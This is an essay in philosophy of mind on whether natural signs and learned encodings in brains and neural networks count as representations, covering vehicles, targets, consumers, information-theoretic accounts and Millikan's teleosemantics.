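# Natural signs and representations: whether learned encodings have vehicles, targets and consumers

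## Natural signs, symbols and the three parts of a representation

In the philosophy of mind, a representation is a state that stands in for something else within some system and can be wrong about it. A street map is a public example, and a person's visual impression of a room is an inner one. Philosophers distinguish representations from natural signs, which are states that vary with other states because of causes or regularities in the world. Smoke varies with fire, and the number of rings in a tree varies with its age, whether or not anyone notices.

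Researchers who study brains and artificial neural networks often find internal patterns that vary with some feature of the world, and they usually call these patterns representations. Whether the patterns are representations depends on what a representation needs beyond covariation. A common answer lists three parts: a vehicle, which is the physical state that bears the content; a target, which the vehicle has the function of standing for; and a consumer, which is a mechanism that takes the vehicle as input and relies on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* distinguishes the question of what makes a state a representation from the question of what gives it its particular content.

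### What spots mean and what bells mean

*Meaning* (Grice, 1957) distinguishes natural from nonnatural meaning. "Those spots mean measles" is an example of natural meaning. A speaker cannot say that the spots meant measles and then add that the patient did not have measles, because if there were no measles, the spots did not mean measles. Three rings on the bell of a bus, which mean that the bus is full, have nonnatural meaning. A speaker can say this is what the rings mean and then add that the bus is half empty and the conductor has made a mistake, because the rings mean that the bus is full even when it is not.

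Four further tests sort the cases the same way. We can infer from the sentence about the bell that something "was meant" by the rings, and that somebody, the conductor, meant it or should have. We can also put the meaning in quotation marks and say that the rings mean "the bus is full". None of this works for the spots, because nobody meant anything by them. The sentence about the spots can be reworded as "the fact that he had those spots meant that he had measles", but the same rewording changes the sense of the sentence about the bell.

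Grice used the example of a tail coat to argue, roughly, that a thing does not acquire nonnatural meaning just because people have learned to respond to it. Many people put on a tail coat when they are about to go to a dance, and many onlookers conclude as much when they see it, but the coat does not mean "I am going to a dance" in the way that the rings of a bus bell mean "the bus is full". Grice proposed that a person means something nonnaturally by an utterance if he intends it to produce an effect in an audience through their recognition of that intention. Drawing Mr X a picture of his wife with another man meets this condition, because the drawing will persuade him only if he takes the artist to be informing him and not doodling. A photograph of the same scene would arouse his suspicions even if he came across it by accident, so showing it to him does not meet the condition.

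Neither kind of meaning fits inner states well. Nobody intends anything by the firing of a nerve cell, so the firing cannot have nonnatural meaning in Grice's full sense. Natural meaning can never be false, and most philosophers hold that a state that cannot misrepresent does not represent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a state that represents cats must misrepresent a dog if the system uses it to label one. The entry allows for odd exceptions, such as a representation with the content "something or nothing". So a theory of inner representation has to find something that can be in error, as the bell can, but that does not depend on anyone's intentions.

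Grice's test is also stricter than what scientists generally want from a notion of natural signs. Dark clouds are correlated with rain but do not guarantee it, and measures of information express such relationships as changes in probability.

### Peirce's triad

An older scheme, from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), includes an interpreter. *A Perfusion of Signs* quotes his definition, in which a sign "stands to somebody for something in some respect or capacity". The thing it stands for is its object. Peirce's third element, the interpretant, is the sign's effect on the interpreter, which can be an understanding or a further sign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs* gives the example of a molehill on a lawn. The molehill is the sign, the mole is its object, and the interpretant is a person's understanding that there are moles about.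 Only some features of the molehill matter to what it signifies. The important one is that moles make molehills, and its colour, which depends on the soil, and its size, which depends on the size of the mole, matter less.

Peirce sorted signs by how they connect to their objects. An icon shares some quality with its object, as a portrait does. An index has a factual, often causal, connection to its object, as a weathercock has to the wind. A symbol depends on a convention, habit or rule, and words are the standard example. A sign can belong to several kinds, and by 1903 Peirce suspected that pure icons and pure indices were hard or impossible to find.

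Natural signs resemble Peirce's indices, except that they don't need an interpreter. For Peirce, nothing is a sign until something interprets it, so smoke over an empty island is not yet a sign in his sense, though it is still a natural sign of fire. Deacon agrees with Peirce in *Symbols Aren't Simple*, arguing that nothing is intrinsically an icon, an index or a symbol, and that a thing becomes one through the response it produces. A moth whose wings resemble bark is an icon of bark for a bird that fails to tell the two apart. On this view, a sketch that nobody ever sees is not an icon.

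### Three contrasts

Arguments about representation often slide between three oppositions that have little to do with one another.

Natural and conventional links differ in how they came to hold. A conventional link depends on agreement or shared practice. Grice warned that his distinction between natural and nonnatural meaning was different, since some gestures mean something nonnaturally without being conventional in any ordinary sense.

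Whether a state merely covaries with something or also stands in for it depends on what some system does with the state. The number of rings in a tree covaries with its age even in a forest that nobody visits. When a forester counts the rings in cores of wood to decide which trees to fell, the count stands in for age in her decision, although the rings have not changed.

Representations also differ in format. A symbolic format has discrete items that combine by rules, like words in a sentence. In a distributed format, the content belongs to a pattern of activity across many units rather than to any single unit. Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, treated the form of mental representation (images, symbolic structures, activation vectors) as an empirical question, and what it is for one thing to represent another as a philosophical one. He added that an answer to either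 question constrains the answer to the other.

The word "symbolic" causes much of the confusion here, because people use it for the conventional side of the first contrast, for one format in the third, and sometimes for anything that stands for something. Deacon's example of the skunk helps to separate these uses. An animal can learn that a disagreeable smell indicates a skunk, but the learned association weakens if the two stop occurring together. Deacon is seldom near a skunk, but he often reads and talks about skunks, and the word "skunk" seems to him to refer to the animal as firmly as "finger" refers to the finger that is always present. His explanation is that the correspondence between word and thing is secondary to a web of relations of a different kind, which maintains the reference even when the two are almost uncorrelated.

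Many learned internal states probably resemble the association with the smell more than they resemble the word, but they can still represent. Cummins's example is a simple visual system whose function is to represent the sizes, shapes and distances of nearby objects. No convention links its states to the layout of a room, and they need not resemble words, but they can still misrepresent the room. The honeybee's dance is a public example of the same sort, which Millikan (2021) uses for another purpose in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*. Turning the dance through 20 degrees corresponds to a shift of 20 degrees in the direction of the nectar, and this rule does not depend on any agreement among bees. A symbolic format does not require convention either. A chess program may store a board position as a matrix of discrete entries, which is clearly a symbolic format, but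 the matrix stands for the position because of its role in the program's computation, not because a community of speakers uses it that way.

### A fuel gauge that can stick

The basic vocabulary is easiest to learn from a simple device, such as the fuel gauge on a standby generator. A float on the fuel moves a needle on a dial, and a switch behind the dial starts a refill pump when the needle drops below a quarter full.

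The vehicle is the angle of the needle. It doesn't include the paint on the dial or the weight of the housing, just as what signified the mole didn't include the colour of the molehill. The float and its linkage are the producer, the mechanism that generates the vehicle. The target is the level of fuel in this tank now. The content is the condition that the level must meet for the needle to be correct, so a needle at the halfway mark has the content that the tank is half full. The switch and pump together are the consumer. They take the needle's angle as input, and they keep the generator supplied only if that angle corresponds properly to the level. An operator who glances at the dial is also a consumer, but the pump works without understanding anything. Whether consumers inside a head can be that simple is a harder question, because an inner reader that had to understand would itself need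 explaining.

If the float jams at half while the tank drains, the content is "half full" but the target is an empty tank, so the needle misrepresents the fuel level. The pump never starts, and the generator stops. By Grice's test, the needle's position does not naturally mean that the tank is half full, because the tank is empty. The needle also no longer carries information about the fuel, because it would stay where it is whatever the level. But it must still have content, because without content it could not misrepresent the tank.

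The jammed gauge also shows that a representation can be correct without carrying information. If someone fills the tank to exactly halfway, the needle is correct by luck, but it covaries with the fuel no better than before. A working gauge is both a natural sign and a representation, and we see that these are separate properties only when it breaks.

### How the main schemes line up

Peirce's later writings draw a distinction close to the one between target and content. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Peirce also uses a fuel tank as an example. When the half-full tank is struck, a listener can tell from the tone that it is not full, but not how much is in it. The actual level is what Peirce called the dynamic object, and the less-than-full tank is the immediate object, which is the object as the sign presents it at that stage. These are not an exact match for target and content, because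 Peirce defined the dynamic object by what inquiry would finally establish, not by any job the sign has to do. His interpretant is also not quite a consumer, because it is an effect on an interpreter, while a consumer is the mechanism in which the effect occurs.

Cognitive scientists more often use a three-box diagram, which Slezak (2001), in *Representation*, reproduces from the philosopher William Bechtel. The boxes are a system that uses the representation, the representation itself, and the thing represented. The diagram includes a consumer but has only one box for the thing represented, so when the gauge jams, it is unclear whether that box should hold the empty tank or a half-full one. Slezak's own objection is that the diagram fails to distinguish internal from external representations. A picture on a wall needs a viewer, and anyone who applies the same arrangement to representations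 in the head is likely to introduce an inner viewer, or homunculus.

Peter Godfrey-Smith works with a stand-in model, which belongs to the project he describes in *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* (2006) of explaining how the internal states of a wholly physical agent could represent the world beyond them. In the model, an agent has to deal with one thing, Y, and does so by consulting another, X. A traveller who plans a route through a city by looking at a map is the obvious case. The model puts use at the centre, and it leaves open what makes X a good or a bad guide to Y.

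The difference between target and content is central to Cummins's theory. He imagined a chess machine that looks ahead and must represent the position after a series of moves. It instead builds a matrix that fits a different position, a stalemate, and so rejects the line it was considering. The target is the position the machine had to represent, and the content is the position the matrix fits. Cummins argued that error is possible only because the two can vary independently.

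Millikan, whose own theory centers on the consumer, thinks that most of this translates into her terms, with the target being what the consumer needs the vehicle to correspond to. She disagrees with Cummins about content. Cummins held that a representation represents whatever shares its structure, regardless of how the consumer reads it. Suppose an installer connects the gauge backwards, so that the needle falls as the tank fills. Each needle position still corresponds to exactly one level, and the gauge is perfectly accurate under some rule of translation, but the pump starts when the tank is nearly full. Millikan objects that on Cummins's view a representation can be correct while the system that uses it breaks down. She also points out that if the rule can be chosen freely, one structure could represent any chess position. Her objection seems hard to escape, at least in the case of the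 gauge.

| Scheme | Vehicle | Target | Content | Consumer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peirce | Sign-vehicle | Dynamic object | Immediate object | Only its effect, the interpretant |
| Bechtel's diagram | Representation | Thing represented | No separate place | System that uses the representation |
| Godfrey-Smith's stand-in model | X, the thing consulted | Y, the thing to deal with | Left for a further theory | The agent that consults X |
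| Cummins | Representation | Target | Content, from shared structure | Enters only through the target |

### Learned encodings

A learned encoding is an internal pattern whose relation to inputs comes from experience or training rather than hand-coding. The term does not imply that the pattern represents anything. Place cells, found in the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory and navigation, are a well-known example. In a rat, each place cell tends to fire when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. In another enclosure, the same cell may be linked to a different spot or to none, so the link must form at least partly as the rat gets to know the enclosure.

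In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) describe a model that learns to classify images from raw pixels. Its early layers may come to detect edges, and its later layers become sensitive to parts of objects. Engineers call such patterns representations, meaning internal encodings of data that a model can use to perform some operation. Landau and Keren accept that usage but argue that the philosophical sense requires more. A researcher would have to identify the vehicles that bear content and explain both how they contribute to success and failure at a task and what causal role they play in the model's processing.

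Learning shapes the vehicle by making a pattern of activity correlate with places or edges. It may also supply a consumer, because training adjusts a network's later layers together with its earlier ones, and a rat's brain has to learn how to use its place cells. Whether learning supplies a target is the least certain. A pattern that varies with edges also varies with the light that reaches the camera and with many other things, and the correlation alone does not determine which of these the pattern has the function of representing.

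## How natural signs carry information, and why that is not yet representation

A learned pattern that varies with edges carries information about edges, much as tree rings carry information about a tree's age. Several philosophers have tried to explain content starting from this kind of information, but they disagree about how reliable the link between a sign and what it indicates has to be.

### Certainty given the signal

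Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, set a very strict condition. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r and k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. The needle of a fuel gauge carries the information that some fuel is left only if, given the reading, there is certain to be some. The role of k is easiest to see in chess. Someone who hears that a player did not move her knight to one square learns where it went if he already knows that only one other square was free.

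Dretske wanted a definition of information that didn't depend on anyone interpreting it, because he hoped to explain minds in terms of information. He started from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, which measures how much information a receiver gets about a source, averaged over all the signals that might arrive. Dretske pointed out that we can average the amounts of information in two messages, but there is no average of the news that his grandmother had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married. So he needed a definition of information that applied to single signals.

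With a threshold lower than 1, such as 0.9, a signal could carry the information that an animal is brown and the information that it is a cow, but not the information that it is a brown cow. If the signal makes each of the first two 0.91 probable, the probability of both together could be as low as 0.82. Such a threshold would also violate what Dretske called the xerox principle, which he accepted. It says that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A, just as a good copy of a good copy preserves the original. With a probability of 0.91 at each link, the probability of A given C can fall below 0.9. Dretske also wanted information to be enough for knowledge. A person who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know, before she looks, that hers is red, and he saw no reason to say that she has the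 information that it is.

On this definition information cannot be false, just as natural meaning cannot be false on Grice's test. A coincidental match does not carry information either. A thermometer in one room carries no information about another room that happens to be equally warm, because it would give the same reading if the other room were colder. A signal rarely carries just one piece of information. A signal that carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and that it is not a circle.

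Hardly any real signal seems to meet the condition of certainty. Suppes objected mainly to this requirement in *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, although he did not think the problem fatal to the general plan. Dretske defended the requirement by arguing that we always treat some conditions as fixed when we assess a channel. The spring in a voltmeter could suddenly go soft, but we ignore that possibility, just as we ignore dust when we call a room empty. Scarantino (2015), in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, replies that this does not deal with ordinary sources of error. We may take the wiring of a doorbell for granted, but children sometimes ring and run away, so the bell does not make it certain that a visitor is at the door.

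The gauge on the standby generator has the same problem. If its float sometimes jams, the needle does not carry the information that there is fuel, even on days when the float moves freely, unless we count a free float as one of the fixed conditions. Dretske admitted that the choice of fixed conditions is partly pragmatic, and here that choice determines whether the needle carries the information.

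Dretske's 1981 book also gives a stronger version of the definition, in which a law of nature or logic must make it impossible for the signal to occur without the state. Scarantino reports that by 1988 Dretske still required a perfect correlation, but asked only that something explain why it persists.

### Changes in probability

Weaker accounts do not require certainty. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) adapts a definition that Millikan proposed in 2000. A state carries "exploitable correlational information" about a condition if, throughout some region and for a single underlying reason, it always raises the probability of the condition or always lowers it. The region can be small, such as one person's adolescence.

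The underlying reason for a correlation matters because an organism has to apply what it learned from past cases to new ones. Suppose a certain shade of green is a sign of harmful bacteria on meat and, for an unrelated reason, a sign of a plant toxin on leaves. Someone who fell ill from green meat and now avoids green leaves is right only by accident. By contrast, someone who has only seen trees with fewer rings can count 42 for the first time and correctly conclude that the tree is 42 years old, because the same growth process produces the rings in every tree.

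Scarantino's own definition is weaker still. It requires only that the signal r change the probability that s is F, given some set of background data d:

P(s is F | r and d) ≠ P(s is F | d).

The change in probability need not follow from a law of nature. The definition covers the cases that biologists and psychologists care about, such as alarm calls that raise the probability that an eagle is near and tracks that raise the probability that a deer has passed. It also separates how much a signal changes the probability of a state from how probable the state then is, which Dretske's definition did not distinguish. A positive test for a rare disease may multiply the probability of the disease by fifty and still leave it unlikely. Scarantino includes both quantities in the content of a signal.

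One drawback is that information no longer guarantees knowledge. Scarantino also concedes that information exists only relative to data that some possible recipient might have, so it is not independent of minds in the way Dretske wanted, although once the data are fixed, it is an objective matter what information a signal carries. The xerox principle fails too. Learning that a fair die landed on 1 or 2 raises the probability of "2 or 3" from a third to a half, and learning that it landed on 2 or 3 does the same for "3 or 4", but a result of 1 or 2 rules out 3 or 4.

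Millikan has since abandoned probabilistic accounts. According to Scarantino, she now treats natural information as the non-accidental repetition of patterns.

### A cow detector in numbers

Suppose a cow is in an animal's view 20% of the time, and the animal's brain enters state R on 90% of the occasions with a cow and 10% of those without. Out of 1,000 occasions, 200 have a cow, and R occurs on 180 of them. R also occurs on 80 of the 800 without a cow, so the probability of a cow given R is 180/260, or about 0.69. R does not carry the information that a cow is in view by Dretske's definition, but it does carry information about cows by Scarantino's, because it raises the probability of one from 0.2 to 0.69.

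Shannon's theory provides a measure of how strong the connection is. It starts from entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about a question. For a yes-or-no question where "yes" has probability p,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

This is 1 bit when the two answers are equally likely and 0 when either is certain. If we know nothing about R, the uncertainty about the cow is 0.72 bits. When R is absent, which happens 74% of the time, the probability of a cow drops to about 0.03 and the uncertainty to 0.18 bits. When R occurs, the uncertainty actually rises to 0.89 bits, because 0.69 is closer to an even chance than 0.2 is. The average is 0.26 × 0.89 + 0.74 × 0.18, or about 0.36 bits. The mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty:

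I(cow; R) = 0.72 − 0.36 = 0.36 bits.

This quantity is symmetric. Knowing whether a cow is in view also reduces the uncertainty about R by 0.36 bits, from 0.83 to 0.47. The symmetry holds whatever the numbers, because mutual information is the average value of log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))], which stays the same when x and y are swapped. So cows carry exactly as much information about R as R carries about cows, yet nobody thinks that cows represent the animal's brain.

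The symmetry also holds for single signals. Scarantino measures the information that one occurrence of R carries about a cow as the logarithm of 0.69/0.2, or about 1.8 bits. The ratio for the information that the cow carries about R is 0.9/0.26, which is the same number.

Information defined by probabilities cannot be false either. On 80 occasions R occurs when there is no cow, but R still raises the probability of a cow, just as it does on the other 180 occasions. Relaxing Dretske's definition allows a signal to occur without the state it carries information about, but it does not allow the signal to misrepresent anything.

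### Too many candidates

R probably also covaries with grass, fences and the smell of manure. As Shea notes, any representation carries correlational information about very many conditions, so we need some way to pick out the one it represents.

Choosing the strongest correlation gives the wrong answer about what R represents. Light from the cow forms a pattern on the retina, the retina sends signals to the brain, and R covaries with every link in this chain. Suppose that R occurs exactly when a certain pattern falls on the retina. The mutual information between R and the pattern is then 0.83 bits, which is all the uncertainty about R, compared with 0.36 bits for the cow. The distality problem is that, if strength decided content, R would represent the pattern on the retina and not the cow. Shea adds that the strongest correlations of a neural representation are usually with other neural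 states. Some weak correlations also matter a great deal. An animal may do well to run from a sound that only slightly raises the chance that a predator is near.

Another problem arises even if we consider only things in the field. Suppose that all 80 false alarms come from horses on dark nights, and that R occurs whenever the animal sees such a horse. We want to say that R represents cows and that the horses cause errors. But R occurs on 260 of the 280 occasions when a cow or a dark-night horse is in view, and never at any other time. Whenever R occurs, then, one or the other is certain to be in view. So by Dretske's definition R carries the information that a cow or a dark-night horse is in view, and does not carry the information that a cow is. The mutual information between R and the disjunction is 0.72 bits, twice the figure for cows. If R means "cow or dark-night horse", it is correct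 every time a horse sets it off, and none of the 80 false alarms is an error. We could add any other cause of error to the list, such as a shaggy sheep seen from an odd angle, and R would never be wrong.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The correlations do not determine which viewing conditions are good, so they cannot establish that R means only what causes it in good conditions. R covaries with horses in the dark just as it covaries with cows by day. Dretske's answer appeals to the information that a state developed to carry during learning, and other theories appeal to other kinds of function. Mann and Pain, who defend a function-based theory, agree that covariance does not constitute content. They distinguish natural covariance from mappings that depend on a function.

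Landau and Keren apply the disjunction problem to a claim about AI models. Huh and colleagues (2024) found that as models get larger and better, they become more alike in which inputs they treat as similar, even when they handle different kinds of data. They suggested that the models are converging on the structure of a single underlying reality. Landau and Keren object that this similarity between models cannot show what any internal state represents, or distinguish a correct state from an error. They also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who proved that the number of possible spurious correlations grows with model size. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported effects disappeared, although some local similarities remained. Researchers who train a probe to predict some property from a network's internal states face a similar difficulty, because a successful prediction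 is also evidence of covariation.

### Ramsey's receptors

Even if R were connected with cows and nothing else, it might not function as a representation. In *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of *Representation Reconsidered*, William Ramsey (2007) complains that people increasingly use "representation" to mean little more than an inner or causally relevant state. If every internal state that responds to a particular input represents that input, even a purely mechanical theory of the mind is representational. Ramsey compares such representations to the celestial spheres, which Copernicus kept although his astronomy no longer needed them to hold the stars in place.

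Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, illustrates Ramsey's job description challenge with an example about kidneys. If a physiologist claimed that kidneys use representations to filter blood, we would want to know what "representations" added to the ordinary explanation. To meet the challenge, a state must be about something and be able to misrepresent it, and what the state is about must be relevant to what it causes. The explanation also has to work without an inner interpreter.

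Ramsey argues that receptors, states that respond reliably to some condition, do not meet the challenge. The infrared sensor in an automatic tap responds to hands and turns on the water, but its role is the same as a handle's. We can describe the tap as recognising hands, but we don't need this description to understand how it works. Ramsey thinks the same is true of edge detectors in the visual cortex and of many patterns of activity in trained neural networks, so both may be only causal relays.

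A system can use a state because of what the state responds to without using it as a representation. Ramsey makes this point in reply to Dretske's later theory, which seems to supply what is missing from natural signs. The theory counts a state as a representation only if selection or learning gave the state its role in behaviour because of what it responds to. In Ramsey's example, someone plants a tree where it will give shade at a certain time of day. She uses the fact that the tree's shadow depends on the sun's position, but she uses it to keep cool, not to find out where the sun is. If she used the tree as a sundial, the shadow would be a representation.

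Ramsey accepts that structural representations, such as maps, meet the challenge. One of his examples is a toy car with an S-shaped groove inside. As the car moves, a rudder follows the groove and turns the wheels, so the car stays on an S-shaped road. The groove stands in for the road although nothing in the car understands it.

Morgan replies that the example of the tree's shadow counts against structural representations, such as maps, as much as it counts against receptors. Structural representations require a homomorphism, a mapping from one system to another that preserves relations but may lose detail. The length of the shadow is homomorphic to the height of the sun, so a person who sits in the shade exploits a homomorphism for a purpose that has nothing to do with representation. Ramsey could answer that she is not using the shadow to guide her dealings with the sun. But Dretske could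 say the same, because he required the success of the behaviour to depend on what the state indicates.

Morgan goes further and argues that receptors are structural representations. In fruit flies, the activity of temperature-sensitive neurons varies with the temperature, so the relations among levels of activity mirror the relations among temperatures. Morgan considers even a dashboard oil light, which is only on or off, a measuring instrument, though a less discriminating one than a fuel gauge. He also compares Dretske's theory with that of the psychologist C. Randy Gallistel, who requires a homomorphism that causal relations sustain and that the organism uses to guide its behaviour. The internal daily clocks of plants satisfy both theories, as those of animals do, so Morgan concludes that neither theory identifies anything distinctively mental.

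Morgan is convincing about the tree, but less convincing when he claims that there is no distinction at all. Any two things that can each be on or off are homomorphic, so the shared structure of the oil light and the engine explains nothing beyond what their correlation explains. A map's structure explains more, because a traveller can use the relations among many places to work out a route she has never taken. Still, Ramsey's tree gives no reason to accept maps as representations while rejecting receptors. In both cases, it matters whether a system uses the state to deal with the thing it corresponds to.

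### Whether covariation is still necessary

A jammed fuel gauge can be right by luck, but this does not show that a consumer could rely on a needle that had never covaried with the fuel level.

Some theories define content almost entirely by what the consumer needs. They hold, roughly, that a state represents the condition under which the behaviour it prompts will succeed. *Consumers need information* (Shea, 2007) develops an objection raised by Godfrey-Smith. We often explain an action's success by saying that a true representation caused it. For example, we might say that the pump kept the generator running because the needle was correct. But if "the needle was correct" only means that the condition for the pump's success held, the explanation amounts to little more than "the pump succeeded because the condition for its success held".

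To fix this, Shea adds an input condition, which requires a state to also carry correlational information about what it represents. We can then explain the pump's success more fully: it responded to a needle whose position tends to follow the fuel level. Some defenders of consumer-based theories deny that they need this condition, but without it they need another account of why correct representations explain success.

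In his later book, Shea requires the correlation to be strong enough, in the region where the behaviour became established, to help explain how that happened. The correlation need not precede the behaviour. During training, an artificial neural network's internal states can come to correlate with features of the world while its outputs improve. Shea also argues that some of a system's states must reflect conditions that already hold, rather than all of them correlating only with what they bring about, because otherwise the system could not adjust its behaviour to different inputs.

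Shea thinks that content can be grounded in structural correspondence, like that between a map and a city, as well as in correlation. But Morgan points out that structure also needs a causal connection. His example is a Somalian cavefish that has evolved in darkness for millions of years. The fish still has an internal clock, which runs on a 47-hour cycle and plays a part in its metabolism. But the clock does not respond to day and night, so it does not represent them by either Dretske's or Gallistel's conditions.

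## What the consumer of a representation does

A system can rely on correlation or shared structure, but neither relation explains what relying on it involves. Millikan's answer, first published in 1984, starts with the consumer. She takes a vehicle's content to be the condition under which its consumer has managed to do its job in the past.

### Millikan's account, step by step

Millikan defines a part's function as the effect that explains why selection kept earlier parts of the same type. Kidneys have the function of filtering waste from the blood because earlier kidneys did so and natural selection favoured animals that had them.

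Her second notion is a "Normal" explanation, an account of how parts of some type performed their function on the occasions when they did. Artiga repeats her example of the heart in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*. The least detailed Normal explanation of how hearts circulated blood includes a supply of oxygen, a closed circuit of vessels and regular electrical impulses. A more detailed one adds the source of the impulses, and a complete one would include the fact that gravity stayed constant. The circumstances included in such an explanation are Normal conditions, and they can be rare. Hardly any sperm meet an ovum, but the presence of an ovum is still a Normal condition for sperm, because fertilisation has never happened without one.

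Artiga uses these notions to state the theory as a definition. A producer P and a consumer C form the right kind of system when

1. P has the function of helping C by producing a vehicle R when a condition S holds, and
2. C has the function of producing some effect E, and the least detailed Normal explanation of how C has done this mentions S.

R is then a representation, and its content is that S holds. "Helping" here means that P and C evolved together, and that P could perform its function properly only if C was there and did its part.

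When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail and other beavers hide. Hiding wasted time and energy unless there was danger, so the explanation of why the response survived has to mention danger, and the slap has the content that danger is approaching. The producer and consumer can also be parts of the same animal. In a red-backed salamander, one mechanism produces an internal state in response to the smell of predators, mainly garter snakes, and another responds to that state by making the animal search less for food. Eating less was worthwhile only when a predator was near, so the state has the content that a predator is near.

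The definition excludes many states that people or animals find useful. Dark clouds don't represent rain, because nothing has the function of producing clouds for those who watch the sky. A contraction of the biceps doesn't represent anything to the bones of the forearm, because the bones have no function of behaving differently when the muscle pulls on them. The definition applies to types of vehicle, so a monkey's alarm call is a representation even if no other monkey is close enough to hear it.

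### Two seconds of waggling

The honeybee dance is the standard example. The producer is a bee returning to the hive after finding nectar, the vehicle is its dance, and the consumers are the bees that observe the dance and fly out. Shea supposes that two seconds of vertical waggling correspond to nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun. In the past, bees that observed such a dance flew 400 metres towards the sun and searched there. The flight fed the hive only if there was nectar there. The Normal explanation of how such flights succeeded therefore includes the presence of nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun, and this is the content of the dance.

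"There is nectar somewhere near the hive" was also true whenever a flight succeeded, but it doesn't explain why this flight worked. A bee that flew towards the sun would have missed nectar on the other side of the hive. The flight also has a series of functions, from covering a certain distance to gathering nectar and helping the colony survive. Every dance contributes to the colony's survival, so we can't use survival to distinguish the content of one dance from that of another.

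Suppose a bee waggles for two seconds although the nectar is only 200 metres away. The content is still that the nectar is 400 metres away, because content depends on how dances of this form led to success in the past, not on what caused this one. The target is the actual location of the nectar, so the dance misrepresents it. The other bees respond as they should, fly past the flowers and find nothing. The fault lies with the producer, which keeps its function even when it fails to perform it. Similarly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it.

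Errors can outnumber correct uses. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, discusses vervet monkeys, which look up when they hear the alarm call for eagles. He imagines monkeys so cautious that clouds and aeroplanes cause most of these calls. Natural selection could still favour the calls, because an unnecessary glance does little harm and an undetected eagle may kill a monkey. All the benefit comes from the times when an eagle is present, so the call means that there is an eagle, however often it is false. Millikan could say the same about the cow detector that horses set off on dark nights. If some mechanism responds to the detector in a way that has helped only when a cow was present, the state represents cows, and it is in error when a horse causes it.

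Behaviour can also succeed when the representation is false. In another of Papineau's examples, a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream because it believes the stream has water. The stream has dried up, but the monkey comes across a pool on the way and quenches its thirst. The belief has still not performed its own function, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream.

Millikan thinks that simple signals have a second kind of content, which directs the consumer to do something. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after a two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A hen's food call represents that there is food at a certain place, and also directs her chicks to go there and eat. The directive content is the effect that the signal has the function of producing in its consumer. Artiga argues that, if this is right, all representations must be pushmi-pullyu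 representations. By the definition above, every representation has a consumer with the function of producing some effect, so every representation would direct its consumer to produce that effect. Even beliefs, which seem only to describe the world, would have directive content. He leaves open whether to drop the directive content or revise the rest of the theory.

### The stand-in model

Godfrey-Smith's stand-in model is a more general form of this account. For the bees in the hive, the dance stands in for the location of the nectar, which they cannot observe directly. Shea stresses that a consumer only has to react to the stand-in, not interpret it.

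The model leaves success undefined. Millikan defines it by what contributed to survival and reproduction in the past, whereas Papineau's theory counts an action based on beliefs as successful if it satisfies desires. In Shea's example, a sound from his laptop causes an internal state that makes him click on an icon to open his inbox. He wants to read his messages, so the click succeeds if there is a new one, and the state has the content that there is a new message. Papineau's theory is still biological, because he thinks desires have biological functions too. The function of his desire for water is to get water into his body, and drinking fulfils that function even if a stomach problem stops the water from doing him any good.

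### Sparks and hormones

A common objection to Millikan's theory is that it counts too many things as representations. In a flintlock pistol, pulling the trigger makes a flint strike a piece of steel, and the spark ignites the powder. The firing mechanism's function is to make a spark when someone pulls the trigger, and the powder's function is to explode when the spark reaches it. The spark therefore has a producer and a consumer, but hardly anyone would say that it represents to the powder that someone has pulled the trigger.

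Vasopressin raises the same problem for Millikan, who might reply to the pistol case that her theory is about biological functions and that pistols are artefacts. The hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, releases this hormone when the blood is too concentrated, and the kidneys respond by returning more water to the blood. To keep the case simple, assume that the hypothalamus detects only one kind of stimulus and that only vasopressin makes the kidneys respond in this way. Both organs evolved to do what they do, so Millikan's theory implies that vasopressin represents that the blood is too concentrated. But the physiological explanation is already complete without this claim, and we learn nothing more from it about how the process works, why it sometimes fails or why it evolved.

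Shea suggests that theories like Millikan's may be correct about some hormonal signals. Artiga (2016) defends such theories more directly in *Liberal Representationalism*, replying to a similar argument by the philosopher Tyler Burge. Burge argues that if correlations and biological functions fully explain what a simple sensory state does, we have no reason to call it a representation. Artiga replies that this assumes that being a representation is something more than having the right functions, which Millikan denies. By analogy, we can explain why a pond freezes by talking only about H₂O molecules, but this doesn't show that there is no water in the pond. He adds that a property can be useful in explanations generally without being useful in every explanation of the things that have it.

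Artiga is right that the objection does not refute Millikan. But he assumes that her theory identifies the right property, and a narrower property might be better. If a smaller group of states has features that make it informative to talk about their content, we have a reason to reserve the word "representation" for them. Philosophers who want to restrict Millikan's theory disagree about what those features are.

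### Detecting one thing in many ways

Burge, Kim Sterelny and Peter Schulte also require the producer of a state to detect a distant condition through a range of cues. Burge's main examples are perceptual constancies, such as our ability to see that an object has the same size whether it is near or far away. He thinks we cannot define representation in terms of anything more basic, but Schulte uses the same requirement in a theory based on functions.

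Artiga describes how Sterelny contrasts piping plovers with ants. Piping plovers are shorebirds that try to distract a predator when it approaches their nest. Predators look different from different distances and angles, but each view causes the same kind of state in the bird's brain and the same behaviour. Some ants carry dead nest mates away, but they respond only to chemical cues. When researchers put extracts of dead ants on live pupae, the workers took 90% of the pupae to the refuse pile.

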